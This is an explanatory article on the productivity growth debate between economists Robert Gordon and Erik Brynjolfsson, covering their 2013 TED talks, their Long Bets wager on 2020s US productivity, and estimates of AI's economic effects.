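# Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon on the future of growth: the 2013 TED talks and the productivity wager

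## The two economists, the TED talks and the terms of the wager

The economists Robert Gordon and Erik Brynjolfsson have disagreed publicly about the future of economic growth in the United States since 2013, when they both spoke at the TED conference. Gordon thinks that the inventions that most improved living standards, such as electric light, running water and the car engine, are in the past, and that computers have not matched them. Brynjolfsson thinks that digital technology, and artificial intelligence (AI) above all, will bring back fast growth after a delay. Some years after the talks, they bet $400 on whether output per hour of work in American business would grow by more than 1.8% a year through the 2020s.

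Gordon teaches at Northwestern University and is both a historian and a forecaster of American growth. His best-known book, *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), argues that the century after 1870 changed daily life in ways that could happen only once. Brynjolfsson was at MIT in 2013 and moved in 2020 to Stanford, where he directs the Digital Economy Lab. He studies what firms gain from information technology, and made his name in the early 1990s with work on why companies were buying computers in bulk while productivity statistics showed no effect.

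At TED2013, held in Long Beach, California, in February 2013, Gordon gave a talk titled "The death of innovation, the end of growth" and Brynjolfsson gave one titled "The key to growth? Race with the machines". The two men debated on stage afterward, and TED's web page for each talk links to the other as the opposing viewpoint. The argument continued in print, and a Cato Institute (2015) volume on the growth slowdown has a chapter from each side.

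### What they are arguing about

The dispute is over labor productivity, which is inflation-adjusted output per hour worked. If a bakery's staff work 400 hours a week and bake 8,000 loaves, their labor productivity is 20 loaves an hour. If they bake 8,160 loaves in the same hours the next year, it rises 2%, to 20.4. For a whole economy, statisticians weight loaves, haircuts and software by price, add them up and adjust for inflation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the result every quarter. According to RAND, the most cited BLS figure is the one for the nonfarm business sector, which excludes farms, general government, households and nonprofits.

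The bakery's 2% rise may have come from a better way of working or from buying another oven. Total factor productivity is an attempt to separate the two. Its growth is the output growth that remains after accounting for growth in both labor and capital. If the bakery's equipment per hour worked grew by 3%, and equipment earns a third of the bakery's income, then equipment accounts for one percentage point of the 2% rise (a third of three). Total factor productivity accounts for the other point, provided the staff are no more skilled than before. The wager is about labor productivity, which includes the whole gain from extra ovens, so an investment boom could help Brynjolfsson win even if total factor productivity barely grew.

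Small differences in annual productivity growth become large when they compound. An hour of work that produces $100 of output today would produce $156 in thirty years at 1.5% growth and $210 at 2.5%. Output per hour would double in about 47 years at the lower rate and 28 at the higher. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) cites a Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projection in which an extra half point of productivity growth leaves federal debt about 40% lower by 2052, relative to the size of the economy. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) estimated that US output in 2019 was about $4.2 trillion lower than it would have been without the productivity slowdown of the preceding years.

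### The record before 2020

Neither man disputes the broad shape of the history. The business school Chicago Booth gives average growth of 2.7% a year for the quarter century after the Second World War, about 1.5% for the two decades to 1994, close to 3% from then to the mid-2000s, and less than half that rate afterwards. From the last quarter of 2007 to the last quarter of 2019, the business cycle just before the pandemic, the BLS figure is about 1.5%. (One sometimes meets 2.7% as the average for the whole of 1947–2007. That cannot be right if the figures for the separate periods are: weighted by their length, they come to about 2.3%.)

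Gordon prefers to compare even longer periods. In *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth* he calculated that labor productivity grew 0.8 percentage points a year faster in the eight decades before 1972 than in the four decades after. On that view, the slowdown began half a century ago and was interrupted by the good years around 2000. Gordon sees that interruption as a one-time gain from putting computers into offices and shops. Brynjolfsson sees it as a precedent, because computers spread during the 1970s and 1980s with little effect on productivity before the gains came.

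They also start from different numbers for the most recent decade. In his argument in the wager, Gordon puts growth in the 2010s at 1.1% a year. Syverson (2026), a Chicago economist who has written with Brynjolfsson, puts it at about 1.5%. Brynjolfsson used 1.4% in Fortune (2026) for "the past decade", which by then meant a later period.

The difference in dates probably explains much of the gap. In the recession of 2008–2009, firms cut hours faster than output fell, and output then recovered before hiring did, so measured productivity jumped. An average that starts in late 2007 includes that jump, but one that starts at the end of 2010 does not. Growth of 2.7% a year for three years and 1.1% a year for the next nine averages 1.5% over the twelve, so the 1.5% and 1.1% figures can both be correct. Revisions also matter, because the BLS recalculates past productivity whenever the Commerce Department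 revises its estimates of output, and Gordon was using the figures available in 2020 or 2021.

The choice of baseline changes how bold the prediction looks. To reach the 1.8% threshold, growth would have to rise by more than 60% from a baseline of 1.1%, but by 20% from 1.5%. Gordon himself had forecast growth above that threshold in his 2010 paper *Revisiting U.S. Productivity Growth over the Past Century*, which put it at 2.05% a year for this sector over 2007–2027. Growth in the 2010s fell far short of that forecast.

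### The bet

Brynjolfsson predicted that productivity growth in the "Private Nonfarm business" sector would average "over 1.8 percent per year" for the decade running from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029, and Gordon challenged the prediction. They registered the wager with Long Bets, a website where the Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking, records public wagers. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, a newsletter essay by a friend and business partner of Brynjolfsson's, gives these terms.

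The wager's registration date is less clear than its text. Kelly Services' *Technology & innovation*, a news digest that relays a Bloomberg report, dates the wager to 2020. The blog post *The Coming Productivity Growth* (2021) shows that it existed by July 2021. Brynjolfsson mentions the pandemic in his argument, so the two can hardly have agreed to the wager before the spring of 2020, and they may have known some of the decade's early results when they signed.

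The prediction does not mention AI or any other cause of growth, although Kelly Services also describes the wager as a bet that AI will raise productivity. If growth averages 2% because of a tight labor market or good luck, Brynjolfsson still wins. AI comes up in the written arguments, which Long Bets requires from both sides.

Brynjolfsson's argument, as Digital Economy Dispatches' *Will AI Revolutionize the Economy?* (2024) and the 2021 blog post report it, sets itself against the CBO's forecast of slow growth and gives three reasons for expecting better:

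- AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity: it spreads into almost every industry, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Brynjolfsson adds that it speeds up discovery itself.
- Such technologies first depress measured productivity, because firms spend heavily on new processes and skills that the statistics mostly miss, and only later raise it. Brynjolfsson calls this pattern the productivity J-curve, and he judged that the US was close to the rising part.
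- The pandemic had pushed firms into remote work and online commerce in a hurry, and government relief spending would keep demand for workers high, which gives employers a reason to economize on labor.

The third reason is temporary by nature. It could raise productivity growth for a few years of the decade, but it is not evidence for the other two.

Gordon replied that 1.8% does not fit the historical record. He argued that the computer revolution's boost to productivity had faded by about 2005, and that heavy spending on digital technology since then had shown little return. Factories had installed many more robots, but manufacturing productivity had not revived. AI had not transformed the sectors that enthusiasts had named, and he gave customer service as an example of work that remained mostly unchanged. Gordon (2021) also argued against Brynjolfsson by name in *Will Robots and AI Revolutionize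 Productivity Growth?*, a set of slides for a conference in Tokyo that March. The slides opened with a passage by Brynjolfsson and his co-author Andrew McAfee as an example of a decade of "techno-optimist" prediction.

Long Now Foundation's *The Rules of Long Bets* requires both sides to put up equal stakes of at least $200 when the bet is made, so the $400 total is most likely the minimum stake from each man. The foundation invests the money, keeps half of any growth to run the service, and gives the rest, with the stakes, to a charity of the winner's choice. According to the 2021 blog post, whichever man loses, the money goes to GiveWell, which directs donations to charities that it finds highly cost-effective. In Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025), Brynjolfsson called the wager "more of a reputational bet", which seems literally true if GiveWell gets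 the money either way.

At even odds, a bettor who thinks an outcome 55% likely takes the same side on the same terms as one who thinks it 95% likely. Gwern, in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, counts this among the site's main defects as a forecasting tool. The foundation's defense is that a plain win or loss forces people to be clear about their terms.

### What the wording leaves open

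The wager's terms are only fairly clear. The prediction specifies the threshold and the first and last quarters, but not the BLS series, the base level or the method of averaging. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question on the wager that repeats the prediction's wording and adds nothing about measurement.

The word "private" makes it unclear which BLS series the prediction refers to. The private nonfarm business sector in the BLS's annual accounts of total factor productivity excludes government enterprises such as the Postal Service, while the quarterly nonfarm business series includes them. The prediction counts in quarters, which suggests the quarterly series. Gordon's 2010 paper also called productivity in the nonfarm private business sector the "more familiar concept", a description that fits the headline number. Government enterprises are too small a part of the total to change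 a ten-year average much.

The starting point could matter more. Growth "from the first quarter" might include growth during that quarter, which would make the base the level at the end of 2019 and give forty quarters of growth. Or it might mean growth from the first quarter's own level, which would give thirty-nine. To average 1.8% a year, productivity in the last quarter of 2029 must be 19.5% above the base on the first reading and 19.0% above it on the second. The two bases also differ because the pandemic reached the US in the first quarter of 2020. Each 1% difference between them changes average annual growth by about a tenth of a percentage point.

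The word "average" in the prediction can also be read in two ways. A compound average is the steady rate that would carry productivity from its first level to its last. A simple average is the sum of the yearly rates divided by their number, and it is always at least as high. If productivity grows by 5% one year and shrinks by 1.4% the next, the simple average is 1.8% and the compound average is 1.75%. The difference is tiny with yearly rates. But the BLS headlines are annualized rates (the yearly growth that a quarter's change would amount to if it continued for a full year), which swing widely. If their standard deviation is five points, a simple average of them overstates compound growth by about an eighth of a point. The compound reading is better because only it tracks how much output per hour has actually risen, but the prediction doesn't require it.

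Rounding and revisions add a little more doubt. A rate of 1.84 percent is "over 1.8 percent", but the BLS would publish it as 1.8. The first estimate for the last quarter of 2029 will come out early in 2030, and the BLS will keep revising it for years.

All of this together amounts to perhaps two tenths of a point, so it would decide the wager only if the result were close. Even then, the Long Now Foundation might never have to rule on it, because its rules let the bettors settle the result themselves if both are alive and agree on who won. According to Kelly Services, Gordon has already said that he is "clearly going to lose".

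## Gordon's case for slow growth

Gordon had been giving speeches on the end of growth since September 2011, and his TED talk, *The death of innovation, the end of growth*, is a short popular version of them. He began it with two pictures of transport. The first was of a horse pulling an open buggy over dirt roads in 1900, at 1% of the speed of sound. The second was of a Boeing 707 some sixty years later, flying at 80% of the speed of sound. Airliners today go no faster, because supersonic passenger flight was a commercial failure. Gordon wondered whether American growth had peaked in the same way.

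Gordon made two separate claims. The first is that recent inventions matter less than the old ones did. The second is that demographics, education, debt and inequality slow the growth of living standards. He called these forces headwinds and said they could cut growth in half even if inventors did as well in future as they had over the past 150 years.

### Inventions that can happen only once

Gordon spends much of the talk comparing American homes and streets before and after electricity, running water and the car engine. In 1885, a typical North Carolina housewife walked 148 miles a year to haul 35 tons of water, and laundry took two days a week. Horses dropped five to ten tons of manure a day on each square mile of city, and their feed took up a quarter of the country's farmland. By 1929 electric light was everywhere and cities had laid water and sewer pipes. There were nine cars and trucks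 for every ten households, up from almost none in 1900.

Each of these changes can happen only once, whether it is homes going from 0% to 100% electric light or a country going from 25% to 75% urban. In his 2014 paper *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth*, Gordon adds that infant mortality fell from 20% to almost zero between 1900 and 1950 and cannot fall that far again.

This is true, but a ceiling applies to one invention at a time. Horse ownership must have had a ceiling too, and transport kept improving after people reached it. So Gordon also has to show that nothing comparable is coming. He argues that people can often foresee new technology long before it arrives. In 1863 Jules Verne imagined motor cars and electric street lights in the Paris of 1960, and in 1900 a writer in the *Ladies' Home Journal* foresaw air conditioning and ready-cooked meals. In MacSurfer's *Your iPhone or Your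 Toilet* (2013), a report on the talk, Gordon says he sees no such list of age-old wishes still to be met. But another of his own examples weakens this argument. Exhibitors at the 1939 New York World's Fair foresaw television and superhighways but not the computer, which is the invention this dispute is about.

Near the end of the talk, Gordon gave the audience a choice. Option A keeps everything invented up to ten years ago, including Google, Amazon and Wikipedia, along with running water and indoor toilets. Option B keeps everything up to yesterday, including Facebook and the iPhone, but the toilet is an outhouse and the water comes in by bucket.

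Few people would probably choose B. But the choice is between one decade of invention and plumbing that American cities took about four decades to install, so it doesn't compare rates of progress. It also measures what people value rather than output per hour. Gordon insists that GDP has always left out much of the benefit of great inventions, including streets without manure. To the extent that GDP leaves out the value of a toilet, that value can't explain why measured productivity grew so fast before 1972.

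### From 2.0% to 0.2%

Gordon made his forecast by subtracting the effects of "headwinds", forces he expected to slow growth, from the past growth rate. In a 2012 working paper, "Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?", he predicted that the disposable income of the bottom 99% of Americans would grow by 0.2% a year for perhaps 25 to 40 years. Income per person had grown by 2.0% a year in the century before 2007. Critics mostly attacked what he said about innovation, so in the 2014 sequel he put the headwinds first. He also stopped relying on any future weakening of innovation. He argued that innovation had already weakened in the early 1970s, and assumed only that its pace over the next forty years would match that of the previous forty.

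The sequel starts from the identity that output per person equals output per hour multiplied by hours worked per person. Growth in output per person is therefore roughly the sum of the growth rates of those two parts, so Gordon can say which part each headwind affects.

| Step | Points subtracted | Growth left (% a year) | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person, 1891–2007 | – | 2.0 | – |
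| Demography | 0.3 | 1.7 | Hours worked per person |
| Education | 0.2 | 1.5 | Output per hour |
| Inequality | 0.5 | 1.0 | The bottom 99%'s share of growth |
| Government debt | 0.2 | 0.8 | Income after taxes and benefits |
| Weaker innovation since 1972 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Output per hour |

The demographic term reflects the retirement of the baby boomers between 2008 and 2034 and younger adults leaving the labor force. For education, Gordon rounds down an estimate by the Harvard economist Dale Jorgenson that schooling will add 0.27 percentage points a year less to growth than it used to. The inequality term extends the trend of 1993–2012, when incomes of the bottom 99% grew half a percentage point a year more slowly than the average. The debt term represents future tax rises and benefit cuts, and Gordon admits that its size is arbitrary. In the talk, he had drawn a curve that ended at 0.2% to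 match British growth in the late Middle Ages and after, and told the audience he could have ended it anywhere. The subtraction also gives exactly 0.2%, which is a reason not to put much weight on the last decimal.

In *Future U.S. Economic Growth*, a set of slides for investors, Gordon (2014) complained that Brynjolfsson and McAfee had no answer to the 1.2 points from the headwinds and argued only about the 0.6 from innovation. The complaint is fair in a debate about living standards, but the wager is about output per hour, and most of the 1.2 points are irrelevant to that. When someone retires, their hours and their output both leave the calculation. Inequality and taxes affect who gets the output, and Gordon counts no effect of either on output per hour. Education is the only one of the four headwinds that does affect it, so the wager is mainly about the 0.6 points from innovation.

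In 2014, Gordon forecast that output per hour in the whole economy would grow 1.3% a year. He took the 1.59% average since 1972 and subtracted Jorgenson's full 0.27 points for education. Some of this may be double counting, since high-school completion stopped rising around 1970 and the average since then already includes the effect. The wager covers only the nonfarm business sector, where Gordon expects faster growth. His 2010 paper, *Revisiting U.S. Productivity Growth over the Past Century*, put the difference at 0.35 points. Adding that to 1.3% gives about 1.65% for the wager's sector. By this rough conversion, Gordon's forecast of "the end of growth" is only 0.15 points below the 1.8% threshold.

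### Why he expects no second computer boom

The 1.59% average covers periods of very uneven growth. By Gordon's figures, output per hour in the whole economy grew by 1.38% a year from 1972 to 1996, 2.54% from 1996 to 2004, and 1.33% from 2004 to 2013. He considers the eight fast years a single burst and offers several pieces of evidence.

Gordon's best argument is about prices. In 1998 the price of computing and communications equipment, adjusted for performance, was falling by 15% a year. By 2012 it was hardly falling. Business spending on this equipment, as a share of GDP, rose steeply in the late 1990s and then fell with the stock market. Gordon (2014), in *The End of U.S. Economic Growth Has Already Happened*, adds that growth in manufacturing capacity peaked in the same years.

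Productivity nevertheless kept growing fast until 2004, well after the spending had dropped. Gordon explains this by citing Brynjolfsson's research, which found that firms need time to learn how to use new equipment. Airlines, for example, installed check-in kiosks between 2001 and 2004 using technology from the late 1990s. So the two men agree that productivity gains can come some years after the spending that produces them.

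Gordon also argues that progress in offices stopped after 2005. In 1970 clerks retyped whole documents on electric typewriters. By 2000 office workers had networked computers, and by 2005 they had flat screens. He supports this with a small sample, his own economics department at Northwestern, which had the same number of staff doing the same jobs in 2013 as in 2002.

This explains fairly well why the boom ended, but it is weaker as a forecast because the evidence concerns the hardware and office software of the 1990s. A boom that began with another technology would not need computer prices to fall by 15% a year again.

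### His forecasting record

Up to 2019, Gordon's published forecasts tended to be too high. In his TED talk, he recalled predicting six years earlier that growth in income per person would slow to 1.3% a year. Growth was slightly negative over those six years, which included a deep recession.

The 2010 paper is a better test. Gordon based its forecast of 2.05% annual growth in output per hour for 2007–2027 on the record of the previous 7, 20 and 116 years. Output per hour actually grew about 1.5% a year, so by the end of 2019 it was some 6% below his projected path. It would have to grow by an average of nearly 2.9% a year over the next eight years to return to that path by the end of 2027. Even the 2014 forecast, 1.65% after conversion, was a little high for the years to 2019.

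So Gordon can't fairly be called a reflexive pessimist, but his forecasts do follow the recent past. He projected 2.05% when the boom was still fresh, then cut his forecast after several poor years. In the wager, he cited his figure of 1.1% for the 2010s. A forecaster who works this way will be roughly right most of the time but will miss turning points, and the wager is about whether the 2020s are a turning point.

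### AI and the share of tasks

In 2014 Gordon treated AI as little more than another name for big data. He complained that the optimists gave no dates or numbers, which the wager later supplied. He objected to particular machines mostly because they did only part of a job. Amazon's warehouse robots could fetch goods but couldn't pack the boxes. A driverless truck would still need someone to find each parcel and take it to the right door.

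Gordon made a similar argument about newer AI in his 2025 interview with Marketplace. He expected AI to raise productivity but said "it's not going to be a revolution", and he doubted that it could automate a large enough share of tasks to matter much for the whole economy. He called smartphones and apps "minor" compared with the change from horses to trucks and from trains to airplanes. He did not expect AI to match electricity or computers, but said he would be happy to be surprised.

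By 2026, AI seems to have surprised Gordon. According to a Kelly Services digest, he now estimates that about a third of American white-collar jobs will be transformed or eliminated within five years. "Transformed" is vague, and the digest doesn't give his reasoning, but the estimate is hard to reconcile with the view that AI can do too few tasks to matter.

Other economists have put the question of tasks into a formula. Neither the formula nor the estimates that follow are Gordon's. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, calculates the gain in total factor productivity like this:

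**productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks**

The same logic applies to a household budget. If a family spends 5% of its budget on heating and heating gets 20% cheaper, the family saves 1% of its budget.

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the inputs MIT economist Acemoglu used. Out of every $100 of output, AI could help with tasks worth $20. Using it pays off in 23% of those, or $4.60. Labor accounts for 53.5% of that, about $2.46, and AI cuts that cost by 27%, saving 66 cents. Productivity therefore rises by 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year.

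Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use the same formula and get a result ten times as large. They start with tasks worth $60 and assume that using AI is profitable in half of them, which leaves $30. Labor's share of that is 57%, or $17.10, and a 40% saving on labor is $6.84, which comes to about 0.68% a year.

Aghion and Bunel get their larger share of tasks from a study that rated jobs by the human abilities they require, while Acemoglu used one that rated tasks directly. They get their larger saving by adding an experiment with programmers to the studies he averaged. Acemoglu's 23% comes from research on computer vision at current costs. Aghion and Bunel assume instead that computing gets 22% cheaper each year, which would raise the figure to about 50% within a decade. They are surely closer to the truth here, since Acemoglu's figure amounts to assuming that AI gets no cheaper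 for ten years. But two of the inputs to what they call their median estimate, 0.68, are at or near the top of the ranges they give. Using the midpoints of those ranges gives about 0.43.

Neither calculation includes the possibility that AI speeds up research, and both rest on studies from 2024 or earlier. The MIT table now also has three scenarios from Anton Korinek and colleagues (2026), who use a similar formula and get gains of 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 points a year up to 2030. Acemoglu remains doubtful about the high end. He told Fortune (2026) in June that very large gains would require something close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can, and that he did not expect it soon.

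The wager is about labor productivity, which tends to rise by more than total factor productivity because firms also buy more equipment. SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* lists Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on labor productivity as 0.1 points a year and Aghion and Bunel's as about 1 point. Both estimates cover a decade starting in 2024, so only the last six of the wager's ten years would benefit, and a gain of 1 point a year would add about 0.6 points to the ten-year average. With that gain, Brynjolfsson would win easily if growth were otherwise 1.5%, for a total of 2.1%, but Gordon would win if it were otherwise 1.1%, the figure he uses for the 2010s, for a total of 1.7%.

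## Brynjolfsson's case for a productivity revival

Brynjolfsson spoke after Gordon and opened *The key to growth?* (2013) by saying that growth was not dead. As evidence, he cited an older technology, the electric motor. American factories began installing electric motors around 1890, but by his account their productivity did not rise for 30 years. The first managers only replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. Their successors redesigned the factories, and productivity then often doubled or tripled.

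Electricity made the redesign possible because it could easily be divided among many motors. A steam engine drove all the machines in a building through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts ran. Once each machine had its own motor, managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work. But *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2017) reports that at least half of American factories had no electric power until 1919, so some of the 30 years passed before many factories had bought motors at all.

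Brynjolfsson argued that general-purpose technologies, such as steam and electricity, cause most economic growth because they set off chains of further inventions. Steam engines first pumped water out of coal mines, then drove ships and trains, and the railroads in turn needed standard time. He said that the computer is the general-purpose technology of our era and that firms have been slow to reorganize around it.

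### Computers, free music and chess

To show that computers were already benefiting the economy, Brynjolfsson said that US productivity was at an all-time high and had grown faster in the 2000s than in the 1990s. Productivity is at an all-time high in most years because it rarely falls for long. The comparison of decades is correct, but it hides the slowdown of the mid-2000s. Gordon had been right about the slowdown, and by 2017 Brynjolfsson and his co-authors were writing about it too.

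Brynjolfsson also argued that GDP misses much of the progress, because it values things at their price and so leaves out Wikipedia, Skype and free music. By the official numbers, the music industry had halved in ten years, yet he was listening to more and better music than ever. He put the missing value at over $300 billion a year, a little under 2% of GDP. Even if all of it had appeared within ten years, it would have added only about 0.2 points a year to growth. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock later accepted that free goods can't explain the whole slowdown, since GDP also missed much of the benefit of radio, antibiotics and vaccines. Free goods also can't help him win the wager, which depends on official figures.

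Brynjolfsson based his optimism about the future on three features of digital technology. Digital goods can be copied perfectly at almost no cost. Computers improve exponentially, and by 2013 a child's PlayStation was more powerful than a military supercomputer from 1996. Brynjolfsson used to teach his students that computers couldn't drive in traffic, but he later rode down Route 101 in a driverless car. Digital inventions can also be combined. One of his undergraduates took only a few weeks to build an app that reached 1.3 million users, because he could build it on Facebook, which ran on the web, which ran on the internet. Brynjolfsson thinks of ideas as building blocks, so each new one makes more combinations possible, whereas people who expect stagnation think of them as low-hanging fruit that runs out.

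Gordon's price figures are a problem for the claim about exponential improvement, since by 2012 computing equipment had almost stopped getting cheaper for a given performance. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock also discuss a problem for the building-blocks argument. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that progress per researcher had fallen in fields from computer chips to crops and drugs, and more combinations don't help much if the useful ones take ever more people to find. Brynjolfsson's best answer is probably machine learning, which in 2013 he called perhaps the most important invention of all. That was a bold claim at the time, and it has held up well. He and his co-authors now hope that AI will make research more productive.

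Later in the talk, Brynjolfsson discussed jobs and wages. Productivity was at a record high, but fewer people had jobs and most Americans' incomes had fallen. He called this "the great decoupling". His example was tax software that cost $39 and did a tax preparer's work faster and more accurately. Millions of people saved money and the software company's founders did very well, but 17% of tax preparers lost their jobs.

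The recession probably caused most of the fall in employment, since the number of jobs passed its old peak in 2014 and kept growing until the pandemic. Brynjolfsson's worry about incomes is close to Gordon's inequality headwind. Neither problem matters for the wager, because software that replaces tax preparers raises output per hour whether or not they find other work.

Brynjolfsson ended his talk with an example from chess. In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Kasparov later organized a tournament in which people and computers could play as teams, and the winning team had neither a grandmaster nor a supercomputer. Brynjolfsson attributed its success to better teamwork and concluded that people should race with machines instead of against them. The example is weaker now, because chess programs have become so strong that a human partner adds almost nothing.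 If the same happens in other work, productivity could rise faster than he expected while workers gain less.

### The exchange on stage

TED's curator, Chris Anderson, then brought the two men together for a debate. According to MacSurfer, Gordon asked whether one machine could ever do the range of things a person does, given that no robot could fly itself from Boston to Long Beach and give a talk. Brynjolfsson replied that machines are most useful when they solve problems differently from people.

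Brynjolfsson asked in turn why it would be bad for robots to let people work fewer hours if the goal of economics is human happiness. Gordon agreed about the goal but said that early retirement for everyone would make government benefit spending grow even faster.

Gordon spoke last. He said that robots would make money for their inventors and owners but replace workers, and that free music was little comfort to people without jobs. This fits badly with the rest of his case, because robots that replaced workers on a large scale would greatly raise output per hour. By the end, both men accepted that technology could hurt workers but still disagreed about whether it would bring fast growth. The audience preferred indoor plumbing to the internet by 60% to 40%, then voted overwhelmingly that progress would accelerate.

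### The productivity J-curve

In the talk, Brynjolfsson explained the delay with a story about factory managers. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) turned this explanation into a model in *The Productivity J-Curve*. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology has to buy equipment, redesign its work and train its staff. Statisticians count the equipment as investment, which is part of output. They mostly leave out the new processes and skills, even though the firm spends wages and working hours on them. Measured productivity therefore falls below its true level. Later, the new processes and skills (the firm's intangible capital) raise output, and measured productivity climbs. The dip and the climb look like a J when plotted over time.

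Suppose a firm's staff work 1,000 hours a week and produce $100 of goods an hour, or $100,000 in all. The firm then moves 100 of those hours to redesigning its work. The other 900 hours produce $90,000, but the staff still work 1,000 hours, so measured output per hour falls from $100 to $90. After a year, everyone returns to production and produces $108 of goods an hour. Measured output per hour rises by 20%, from $90 to $108, although it is only 8% above the original $100. The firm gave up $520,000 of goods during the redesign, and at an extra $8,000 a week it needs 65 weeks to make that up.

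If the firm kept a tenth of its hours on redesign forever, measured output per hour would always be too low, but after the first drop its growth rate would be right. Growth is wrong only while the amount of hidden investment is changing relative to everything else. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in the working paper that preceded the published article, give a formula for the error in total factor productivity. In words, it is:

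**understatement of growth = hidden investment per dollar of visible investment × visible investment's share of output × (growth of investment − growth of the capital stock)**

Suppose firms spend 2% of output on software, and every dollar comes with $9 of hidden investment. If software spending grows by 8% a year and the stock of software by 5%, the official figures understate growth by 0.54 percentage points a year (9 × 0.02 × 3). If both grow at the same rate, there is no error. This is why research and development barely distorts the figures, even though it also comes with a lot of hidden investment. Firms have increased it steadily for decades, so the spending and the stock grow at similar rates.

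The $9 figure comes from stock market valuations. Earlier work by Brynjolfsson and others found that each dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of a firm's market value, with a standard error of $4. The 2018 paper mostly uses $10, and treats the $9 above the first dollar as hidden investment and the cost of adjusting to new equipment. This works only if share prices are right, because a bubble in technology stocks would look the same as a build-up of hidden assets.

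The later rise in total factor productivity is partly a measurement error, because statisticians attribute gains from unmeasured capital to efficiency. The wager is about labor productivity, so the whole rise would count in Brynjolfsson's favor.

### What the J-curve says about the slowdown

The J-curve does not explain why productivity growth fell after 2004, according to its inventors' own calculations. In the 2018 paper, correcting for hidden investment raises growth in total factor productivity for 2005–2017 from 0.40% to 0.85% a year. But it raises growth for 1995–2004 by more, from 1.63% to 2.53%, which makes the slowdown larger. In their revised working paper, the three economists put corrected productivity 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Most of the gap had therefore opened before the slowdown began.

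They also found that the effects of AI were still small, though growing. This is a problem for Brynjolfsson's side of the wager. He argued that the US was close to the rising part of the curve, but in the 2018 paper only computer hardware had reached it. Software was still in the dip, and AI had hardly started. Most firms began using generative AI only after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If they then put serious effort into reorganizing, the dip would come during the wager's decade and count against him. The 2017 paper cites a study in which firms' gains from computers peaked after about seven years. Seven years after ChatGPT's release is November 2029, in the last quarter the wager covers.

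The 2017 paper has a better argument for his side, which is that slow productivity growth in one decade does little to predict growth in the next. In US data since 1948, the correlation between labor productivity growth in one ten-year period and the next is only 0.09. This is weak evidence, because seven decades contain only six pairs of consecutive, non-overlapping decades, but it does count against Gordon's habit of projecting the recent past forward. If the last decade doesn't help predict the next, the obvious forecast is the long-run average, which requires no theory about AI. That average was about 2.2% a year from 1947 to 2019, above the wager's 1.8%.

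The same paper compares the spread of computers with that of electric motors and car engines. Productivity grew slowly from 1890 to 1915, quickly until 1924, slowly until 1932, and then by 2.7% a year from 1933 to 1940. Productivity in the computer era had followed the same pattern through the slowdown after 2004, so a second boom might come next. But the earlier period is only one precedent, and the years after 1933 were also a recovery from the Great Depression.

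### One job and the whole economy

The best-known evidence that AI can raise productivity quickly is a study of customer support by Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, *Generative AI at Work* (2023). A software company gave its support agents an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats, which agents could use or ignore. The company introduced the assistant gradually, so the economists could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't yet. In data on 5,179 agents, the assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14% on average. Novices and less skilled agents gained 34%, while the most experienced gained very little.

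In an interview for McKinsey's *Is the AI productivity story at a turning point?*, Brynjolfsson said that the less skilled agents became almost as good as the best ones. Some people who ran call centers told him they no longer needed to hire as many top agents. He thought this was short-sighted, because the AI had learned from those agents.

A real gain like this may not show up in national figures. Call centers employed about 2.2 million Americans in 2015, and private nonfarm employment was about 122 million in mid-2016. The 2017 paper estimates that if AI let call centers do the same work with 60% fewer people, US labor productivity would rise by 1%, perhaps over ten years. By the same arithmetic, a 14% gain would let them do the same work with about 270,000 fewer people and raise national productivity by 0.2%. Over ten years, that is 0.02 points a year, too small to detect in the quarterly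 data. Even this assumes that the people who leave find jobs of average productivity.

Automation raises productivity growth more when it affects larger occupations. If self-driving vehicles cut the number of drivers from 3.5 million to 1.5 million over a decade, productivity growth would rise by 0.17 percentage points a year. Some gains from AI also cancel out, because one firm's gain is often another's loss in targeting advertisements and trading securities, two of the most profitable early uses of AI.

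Brynjolfsson expects AI to raise productivity faster than electricity did, because it needs little new hardware or skill. A factory owner had to buy motors and rewire the building, but an office worker can open a chatbot in a browser and type in plain English. This should help firms get the technology sooner, but it helps less with reorganizing around it. Brynjolfsson told McKinsey that reorganizing is the hard part and that most companies are struggling with it. The support agents kept their old jobs and just got a better tool, much like the factories that replaced the steam engine without reorganizing. The slow growth of online shopping is discouraging, because it too required little more of customers than a browser. Its share of US retail sales rose from 0.2% in 1999 to 9% in 2017.

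### Can the delay argument be wrong?

Almost any productivity record seems to fit the J-curve, because its believers can read weak figures as a sign of investment and strong ones as a sign that the investment is producing returns. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock admit that claims about the promise of early-stage ideas are "difficult to falsify until they play out", which could take decades. The 2017 paper lists technologies that have not met expectations despite a long wait, including fusion power, which had been described as 20 years away for 60 years.

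The wager is a partial answer to this because it has an end date. If growth averages 1.5% through 2029, Brynjolfsson loses, however good the 2030s may look. He could still say, with some justification, that he was wrong only about the timing, since the J-curve doesn't specify how long the dip lasts. A win would not prove the theory either, because he predicted only the rate of growth, not its cause.

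Data on individual firms would be a better test of the theory. The 2018 paper proposes that if investment in a technology doesn't create sizable intangible assets, the technology isn't general-purpose. The J-curve also implies that firms in the dip are spending a growing share of their hours on redesign and training. If productivity is weak and that share isn't growing, hidden investment doesn't explain the weakness.

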